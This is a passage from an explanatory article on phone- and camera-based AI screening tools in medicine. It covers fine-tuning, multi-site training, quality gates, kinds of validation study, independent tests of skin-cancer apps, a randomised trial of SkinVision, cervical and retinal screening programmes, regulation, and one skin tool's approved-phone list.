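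The same kind of correction made agreement with the hospital's measurements worse. Those errors went in both directions, so no constant could remove them. Part of that disagreement didn't come from the network. An uncertain reference standard can make a new device look worse than it is, and in those ten patients the sonographer's own handheld measurements differed from the hospital's by 14.4 millimetres, compared with 12.7 for the network's.

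### Fine-tuning on a few local patients

Fine-tuning on local pictures can improve the ranking, but with very few pictures it can also make a working network less accurate. Gao and colleagues continued training a network on 2 to 27 handheld images and tested it on patients they had left out. With two images, the average difference from a hand-drawn outline rose from 9.5 to 11.8 millimetres, presumably because the network fitted those two heads too closely. With four or more images, the error fell as the number grew, but no result, even with 27, was significantly better than the original network's. The study had only 18 test patients and could have missed an improvement smaller than about 3 millimetres.

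Gu and colleagues had more success with a program that tries several kinds of adaptation and keeps the original network unless tests on the labelled local images support a change. Across 13 classification transfers, mostly with 12 labelled images each, the average AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.84. They repeated the process with four different draws of labelled images, which gave 52 decisions. Nine of these made the network worse, in one case by 0.18. Choosing the version with the highest score on the labelled images made it worse 13 times, by as much as 0.34. Outlining improved far more. With 20 labelled images, the average overlap rose from 0.48 to 0.77, and no transfer got worse. The gain was larger partly because some of the original networks had failed almost completely, and partly because one outlined image contains thousands of labelled pixels, while a diagnosis is a single label.

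A dozen labelled pictures are enough to try fine-tuning but not to show that it worked. Fine-tuning the cervical network substantially reduced its errors only with images from a few hundred local women, and refitting the fingernail app in Bihar hardly improved its detection of anaemia. A separate test requires additional patients.

### Training on several sources

Pooling pictures from several clinics didn't help on average in the glaucoma study, although it should make any one clinic's camera a less reliable clue to the diagnosis. Networks trained on two collections together had an average AUC of 0.695 on the third, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one. The pooled result fell between the results of training on each collection alone. Pooling therefore has some value as protection against a bad choice of training data, because a developer can't know in advance which collection will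 suit a new clinic.

Training on two sources may not be enough, and it can introduce a new shortcut. In one collection, 56 percent of the images show glaucoma, and in another, 26 percent. A program that only recognised which of these two collections an image came from would have an AUC of 0.66 on a pooled test.

Training methods designed to ignore differences between data sources have also had modest results. Urooj and colleagues list results for networks trained on three retinal image collections and tested on a fourth. With one standard network, ordinary training gave 62.7 percent accuracy. Only one of the eleven specialized methods did better, at 63.1 percent.

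Pooling helps more reliably when the pool includes the device the clinic will use, as with the cervical photographs. For any other device, a test on a random split of the pooled images is as misleading as it was for the eardrum images. The glaucoma networks trained on two pooled collections had an AUC of 0.91 on held-back images from those collections and 0.695 on the third. Developers with several sources can get a more realistic estimate by testing on each source in turn after training on the others.

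### Large pretrained models

Foundation models extend pooling to hundreds of thousands of pictures. RETFound learned from 904,170 retinal photographs by filling in hidden parts of them, so the photographs didn't need diagnoses. *FunduSegmenter* (2025) adapted it to outline the optic nerve head. The adapted model did better overall than competing methods, including on collections it wasn't trained on.

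For diagnosis, the advantage is less clear. In *Evaluating Fundus-Specific Foundation Models for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2025), an ordinary network with about 5 million weights, pretrained on everyday pictures, matched or beat RETFound, which has about 307 million. The study suggests that RETFound learned the broad structure of the retina but missed some of the small deposits that mark the disease. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that large retinal models helped only with the hardest task tested, grading diabetic eye disease.

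Models for microscope slides of tissue provide the most direct evidence on devices and clinics. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises two evaluations. In the first, a simple program could identify a slide's hospital from the features of nine out of ten models, with 93 to 99 percent accuracy. Diagnostic errors also tended to be linked to the hospital. In the second, none of 20 models was fully robust to differences between hospitals, and correcting both the colours and the features didn't eliminate the loss.

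The second evaluation found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study that scanned the same slides on different devices and found that neither a model's size nor the scale of its training reliably predicted robustness. In that study, changing the scanner mainly harmed the calibration of the models' probabilities and left AUC largely stable. The 2026 paper proposes further training on matching tissue patches from different scanners and stains, so that the model learns to give them similar features. Developers of phone screening models could try the same with pictures of one patient taken on several phones. A large model may be a better starting point than a small one, but it still needs to be tested locally.

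### Refusing poor pictures and doubtful cases

A quality gate is a program that checks each picture for blur, poor light or bad framing, and asks for a new one if the picture fails. In *DermAI*, Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025) built such checks into a phone app for photographing skin lesions. Models trained on public collections still failed on the app's pictures, so good picture quality evidently doesn't make up for pictures being unlike those a model was trained on. Fine-tuning on local data improved the models.

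Gates also leave some people without a result, as happened to about a quarter of the babies in the London jaundice study. Published sensitivity figures usually exclude these people.

Suppose a gate rejects 20 percent of the 10,000 villagers from the earlier example, regardless of health. Of the 200 ill people, 40 get no result, and the tool finds 133 of the remaining 160. Its reported sensitivity, which leaves out the 40, is still 83 percent, but it has found only 67 percent of the ill. Even if clearer pictures raised sensitivity to 90 percent, it would find 144 people, fewer than the 167 it found with no gate. If sensitivity stayed at 83 percent and the service examined everyone the gate rejected, it would find 173 ill people, but it would need 3,113 examinations instead of 1,392 with no gate, or 18 for each case instead of about 8.

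A model can also abstain based on its score instead of the quality of the picture, as when the skin-lesion tool left doubtful cases to a specialist. With the two bell curves used earlier for the invented clinic, withholding a verdict when the score is within half a standard deviation of the threshold excludes 24 percent of people. Accuracy among the rest is 91 percent, compared with 84 percent when everyone gets a verdict.

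Abstention doesn't give this protection with phone A. The tool still gives a verdict to 76 percent of healthy people and wrongly flags 91 percent of those. This happens because abstention filters out cases that were difficult on the old phone, and can't detect that a new phone has shifted everyone's score.

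## Tests in new places and with real users

A tool that abstains on doubtful cases can still give wrong answers with high confidence on photos from a new phone, so its makers need to test it outside the clinic where they built it. Different tests check different ones of the four assumptions behind a validation score: that the score isn't due to luck or leakage, that the share of ill people stays the same, that the score is calculated per person rather than per picture, and that new pictures resemble the old ones.

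### Five kinds of test

| Test | What is new | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same clinic | The patients | Luck, leakage and picking the best of many versions |
| Another site | Patients, staff, light and often the camera | Resemblance of the pictures, with all causes mixed |
| Another device, same patients | The camera | Resemblance of the pictures, camera only |
| Prospective study with the intended users | The whole procedure, bad pictures included | The real share of ill people, and one verdict per person |
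| Randomised trial | A comparison group without the tool | Whether the verdicts improve anyone's health |

The invented clinic could run the easiest of these tests next month. It would freeze the network and threshold, photograph its next 200 patients and score each of them once. This would detect whether luck or repeated photographs of one person had inflated the performance figure, but not whether the network relied on a shortcut created by the clinic's routine.

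Testing a model at a second site shows whether it works outside the clinic where it was trained, provided that the site's pictures aren't already in the training set, as happened with some public skin collections. If accuracy falls there, the clinic won't know whether the phone, the lighting or the patients caused the drop. Photographing the same people with two phones isolates the effect of the phone.

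In a prospective study, the team finalises the tool and the analysis plan before recruiting anyone. It then enrols the people who would normally use the tool, lets the intended users take the pictures, and counts everyone in the results, including those without a usable picture.

Even a tool that is always right may not help patients, because a positive result does good only if it leads to earlier or better treatment. A randomised trial tests whether the tool helps patients by offering it to some people and not to others.

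A prospective design strengthens a study, but a prospective study at the original clinic with the original phone provides no evidence about other cameras.

### Ten skin apps on 193 lesions

In December 2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine* published an independent test, led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University, of ten apps that assess skin lesions from photographs. All ten were available to the public in April 2026. The team gave each app two photographs from each of 193 patients. Of the lesions, 83 were cancerous or precancerous and 110 were benign. The targets were 90 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity.

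The percentages below come from Гоменюк (2026), *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи*, a report on a Russian science site, and the counts are calculated from them.

| | Worst app | Best app | Apps that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancer and precancer | 42.2% (35 of 83) | 96.4% (80 of 83) | 2 |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% (88 of 110) | 1 |

No app met both targets. The two with high sensitivity achieved it by flagging nearly every lesion. An app that flagged all 193 lesions without analyzing them would have a sensitivity of 100 percent, and 43 percent of its alarms would be correct.

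Results for melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, varied even more. Two apps caught every melanoma, but their specificity was no higher than 15 percent. Another app missed all 20 (Yu, 2026, *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use*). Even with so few cases, the 95 percent interval for that app's sensitivity ends at 16 percent. The interval for the best specificity runs from 72 to 86 percent, so the one app that met the specificity target may fall short of it.

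The researchers uploaded photographs taken in a clinic, so users didn't take the pictures on their own phones. Clinic photographs are probably sharper and better lit than users' own, which would make the apps seem more accurate than they are in ordinary use. But any app that normally guides its user in taking the picture loses that help when someone uploads a finished one, so the test could have overstated or understated the apps' accuracy.

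The other limit is that doctors had already chosen these lesions for biopsy. The benign ones looked suspicious enough for a doctor to cut them out, and ordinary moles should be easier to identify as benign. This spectrum effect probably lowered the specificity of all ten apps.

Two other tools also clear few such lesions, and neither would have come near the 80 percent target. DermaSensor, a probe for doctors that uses light instead of photographs, had a sensitivity of 95.5 percent and a specificity of 20.7 percent in its main study, according to Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, a copy of its US authorisation record. DERM+, which analyses phone pictures taken through a magnifying lens, caught 94 percent of melanomas and cleared 24.4 percent of the biopsied benign lesions, HealthDay reported.

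Low specificity on biopsied lesions is therefore weak evidence against an app, but low sensitivity is much stronger evidence. The worst app missed 48 of 83 cancers and precancers that a doctor had already found worrying, and eight of the ten apps missed more than a tenth of them. The result can't be extended to every product on sale, because many others exist. A European review found 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer in 2026, according to Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* (2026).

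### A randomised trial of one skin app

SkinVision, a Dutch app that rates a photographed lesion as low, medium or high risk, has been tested in a randomised trial. Researchers at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had first compared 18,960 people who used the app with 56,880 who didn't. *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* describes how they matched the two groups by age, sex, earlier skin cancer and other characteristics. The users had more diagnoses of skin cancer and precancer, but also of benign lesions. That comparison can't show that the app found the cancers, because people who download a skin app may already have a spot that worries them.

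Random assignment removes this problem. *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT* reports on 19,009 members of a Dutch health insurer who agreed to take part. Three in five got free access to the app and the rest got ordinary care. The results after 12 months were:

| | Offered the app | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Claims for benign lesions | 3.9% | 2.6% |
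| Average cost per person | €63 | €47 |

For every 1,000 people offered the app, about 13 more had a claim for a benign lesion. About 4 more had a skin cancer diagnosis, but the interval for that difference runs from about 1 fewer to 9 more, so it could be due to chance. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports melanoma rates of 0.26 percent with the app and 0.31 percent without it. The trial had only about 50 melanomas, far too few to rule out a benefit.

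The comparison group may also have been unusually alert. The researchers invited about 226,000 people, and those who joined were nearly three times as likely to be diagnosed with a cancer or precancer as those who didn't reply. The researchers also told the comparison group to see a doctor about any worrying spot. Marlies Wakkee, who led the trial, thinks this could have hidden a benefit of the app. In a second phase, everyone got the app for a year. This phase has no comparison group without access, but it may show how use changes over time.

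The trial measured diagnoses and costs, not deaths or the stage at which doctors found the cancers. An app could in principle help by finding the same cancers earlier. SkinVision helped pay for the trial, which if anything makes the unfavourable result more credible.

Earlier accuracy studies couldn't have predicted this outcome. Four of them compared the app with biopsies and found sensitivities from 57 to 87 percent and specificities from 27 to 83 percent. The outcome also depended on how often people opened the app, whether a low rating kept them at home, and what they would have done without the app. In a small pilot, half of 50 patients who wanted to see their doctor about a lesion said that a low-risk rating would make them stay at home. This would spare them an unnecessary visit, but delay treatment if the rating was wrong.

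Other teams are testing tools with clinicians as the users. A trial of one tool, Dermalyser, assigns whole clinics rather than individual patients and involves about 30 primary care centres in five countries, according to a registry entry copied by Syfrah.

### Cervical screening in nine countries

Researchers who found that their cervical network failed on a new phone now work on PAVE, a programme that uses one dedicated camera at every site. PAVE screens women with an HPV test first and uses the network only for those who test positive. Women take their own vaginal samples for the test, which sorts positive results into four groups by how readily the virus types cause cancer. Those who test positive then have a cervical photograph and a biopsy, and the network classifies each photograph as normal, indeterminate or severe.

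In *Initial evaluation of a new cervical screening strategy combining human papillomavirus genotyping*, Befano, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2025) studied 1,832 HPV-positive women from nine sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia. The virus group and the network's classification each predicted who had advanced precancer or cancer, even after the researchers accounted for the other.

*Novel screening and triage approach to detect cervical precancer* (De Sanjosé, 2026) is a later, larger analysis of the programme, which had by then enrolled 50,450 women and had complete data on 7,535 with a positive test. It probably includes the women from the first analysis, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Of the women without known HIV infection, 5.9 percent had advanced precancer or cancer, compared with 12.2 percent of the women with HIV. The risk was 1.8 percent for women with the least dangerous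 virus types and a photograph rated normal, and 42.6 percent for women with HIV, the most dangerous type (HPV16) and a photograph rated severe.

Only part of that 24-fold range comes from the network, because virus type and HIV status also contribute to it. A fairer measure of the network would be the difference between normal and severe photographs among women with the same virus group and HIV status.

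The design has several strengths that most studies of phone tools lack. The biopsies didn't depend on the network's result, so the study could find cases that the network classified as normal. About 530 women had advanced precancer or cancer, enough for a fairly precise estimate. Testing for HPV first also raises the prevalence among the women the network assesses. If women with a negative HPV test had no disease, the 5.9 percent prevalence in this group would correspond to 1.6 percent of all the women tested, so the HPV test makes a positive result from the network much more reliable.

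If all the enrolled women had been tested, at least 13,600 would have tested positive at the reported rates, so complete data on 7,535 would cover little more than half of them. The risk estimates could be wrong if the missing women differed from the rest. Even in the lowest-risk group, about one woman in 56 had serious disease, so a clinic that sent that whole group home would miss some cases. Clinicians in this phase saw the HPV results but not the network's classification, so the study tests prediction and doesn't yet show that women fare better when clinicians act on the classification.

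### Retinal screening from Thailand to Pune

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had done very well on stored photographs, but it ran into problems when Google placed it in 11 Thai clinics. The company's researchers reported in 2020 that the system rejected 21 percent of the first 1,838 pictures as ungradable, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they couldn't darken. It referred those patients to a specialist, who might be in another town, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections delayed uploads and held up the queue of patients.

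Later results were much better. In a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, published in 2022, the system detected 91 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85 percent for retina specialists who read the pictures. Specificity was about 95 percent for both. The early problems had come from rooms, cameras and procedures, which a test on stored photographs doesn't cover. The 2022 study had no comparison group without the system, so it measured accuracy in use but not the effect on patients' sight.

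Running the software on the camera avoids the need for an internet connection. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes a test of Medios-AI, which runs on a handheld retinal camera built around a phone. Researchers in Pune, India, photographed 371 eyes of 193 adults with that camera and with a larger hospital camera. Two ophthalmologists graded the hospital pictures without seeing the software's results.

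| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three diseases | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| Glaucoma | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 84.6% | 99.0% |

The top figure is higher than those below it partly because the software could detect a problem without naming the right disease. When it could not distinguish between two of the diseases, it reported "either". The top figure is the relevant one for a screening service that sends everyone with a positive result to an eye doctor.

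It is probably too favourable, though. The researchers enrolled only people with one of the three diseases or a normal retina, all at one eye institute, so the test left out people with other eye problems, who would turn up at a village screening. They also excluded ungradable pictures. If a service could not grade 21 percent of its pictures, as happened at first in the Thai clinics, and this affected ill people as often as anyone else, a sensitivity of 99.3 percent on the rest would mean finding 78 percent of the ill. Despite its title, the article describes a test more like a second-camera comparison in a specialist clinic than a field study.

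### Looking for eye tumours at home

CaptureTumor, an app for detecting cancers on the surface of the eye, was given directly to its intended users. HealthDay (2026) reports that Ruixin Wang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in China trained the network on 12 years of pictures from slit lamps, the microscopes that eye doctors use, and then adapted it to phone photographs. The app guides the user in taking the picture and then rates the lesion. AUC was 0.945 on slit-lamp pictures and 0.905 on phone pictures that the team had enhanced, so performance fell only slightly with the change of device.

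The team's advertisements for the app reached 256,053 people, and 614 of them screened themselves at home with their own phones. Doctors confirmed 20 cancers, an impressive yield for a rare disease. Of these, 19 were new diagnoses, and no patient needed an eye removed.

About 3 percent of the 614 people had cancer, far more than in the general public, so many had presumably responded because they had noticed a spot on their eye. The results therefore describe people with a visible concern. In a screening of a whole town, far fewer of the people flagged would have cancer.

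The study reports a sensitivity of 89.3 percent, a specificity of 95.9 percent and an AUC of 0.977 "at the population level". Twenty cancers can't produce a sensitivity of 89.3 percent, since 17 out of 20 is 85 percent and 18 out of 20 is 90 percent. The figure must count something else, perhaps pictures or a wider group of lesions (25 out of 28 would fit). Unless doctors examined or followed up the people the app cleared, some missed cancers may not have been counted, and the true sensitivity could be lower. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the 19 patients would have seen a doctor soon anyway.

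### What regulators require

US regulators address some of these weaknesses in an unusually specific rule for software that diagnoses disease from retinal photographs. A company has to test the software under the expected conditions of use and measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera. It must give confidence intervals, and it can't treat several pictures of one patient as independent without justification. The label has to describe the patients and clinics in the test.

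That rule doesn't cover other kinds of tool. For AI devices in general, the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which isn't binding, recommends reporting results by patient group, clinical site and equipment, and having a plan to monitor accuracy after sale. The FDA can still set conditions for a single product. When it authorised DermaSensor in 2024, it required further testing in groups of patients who had contributed few melanomas to the original studies.

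The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk. Software that informs a diagnosis belongs in Class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by governments, must then assess it before sale. Makers of phone software must consider the features of the phone and the surrounding light. They must also define the intended patients, collect data after sale and, for Class III, update a safety report at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a minimum accuracy for each phone or skin type.

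In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require makers to follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) separately advises the National Health Service on which products to use. In an earlier review of AI tools for melanoma, NICE's *Clinical and technical evidence* notes that no included study reported outcomes that matter to patients. It also notes that most of the studies took place in hospitals, which limits what they show about patients seen by family doctors.

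Incident reports are a poor way to find missed disease, because people don't know when a tool has wrongly cleared them. In the village example, the tool clears about 8,600 people, of whom 33 are ill. If the service examined 500 of the cleared people at random, it would expect to find only two of the 33. Linking the tool's results to later diagnoses in hospital records would find more, though with a delay.

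A change of phone is easier to notice. In the village example, if specificity fell slightly on a new phone, the share of people flagged would rise from 13.9 to 16.4 percent. After about 1,000 people, a service could just distinguish that rise from chance, but only if it records the phone model with each result.

Updates also complicate monitoring. After a Belgian study found that SkinVision's app had a sensitivity of 83 percent, the company said that the data came from 2021 to 2023 and that updated versions reach about 90 percent. Both statements may be true, but an independent test of an old version can't confirm the accuracy of the new one.

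### A skin tool certified for 34 phones

In June 2026 the British company Skin Analytics announced DERM Zero, which assesses skin lesions from ordinary phone photographs without a clinician's review. Skin Analytics (2026) calls it the only smartphone-compatible product of its kind with a Class III mark under the EU regulation, and lists Scarlet (number 3022) as the notified body. DERM, the underlying software, has had its mark since February 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification*.

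The product's legally required labelling supports the announcement. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026) carry the number 3022 and cover phone photographs taken without a dermoscope. They also refer to a safety summary in EUDAMED, the EU's database of devices. The regulation requires such a summary only for implants and Class III devices. Because the labelling is the company's own document, independent confirmation would have to come from Scarlet's certificate or the database entry.

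The announcement's "standard smartphone" means one of 34 models. Skin Analytics' *Approved Hardware List* (2026) includes only 20 iPhones and 14 Samsung phones for pictures taken without a dermoscope. The announcement lists 33, omitting the iPhone Air. The approved list does not include the iPhone 12 or the basic iPhone 13. It cites the same qualification document for 33 of the 34 models and gives no accuracy figures for any of them. Performance on any other phone "would be unpredictable", according to Skin Analytics' *What do we mean by hardware?*.

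Restricting the tool to tested phones is sensible, because a new camera can make it less accurate, but the certificate may then cover only a narrow range of phones. A poor district where people own cheaper phones that are not on the list would not benefit from the tool, and anyone who used it on an unlisted phone would be outside the tested conditions.

The company's record in British hospitals covers more than 230,000 patients and 20,000 detected cancers, and the company reports that DERM finds 98 percent of cancers. That record comes mostly from a different procedure, in which staff photograph lesions through a dermoscope. Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use* (2026), written for clinicians, warn that specificity is expected to be lower with phone photographs alone. They advise using such photographs only when a patient has no access to a dermoscope or the lesion is too large for one.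 Both sets of instructions state that the company tested DERM mainly on skin types I to IV, and the clinicians' version urges caution with types V and VI.

The instructions also differ on who should use the results. The clinicians' version, for DERM 5.0, allows patients to take pictures but not to use the results. The patients' version, for DERM 5.1, presents the tool as a self-check that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. Disease will probably be milder and less common among people who check themselves at home than among patients referred urgently by a doctor, and home users will take the pictures without trained staff. The hospital figures can't replace a prospective study of home users on the approved phones, with follow-up of everyone who gets a reassuring result.
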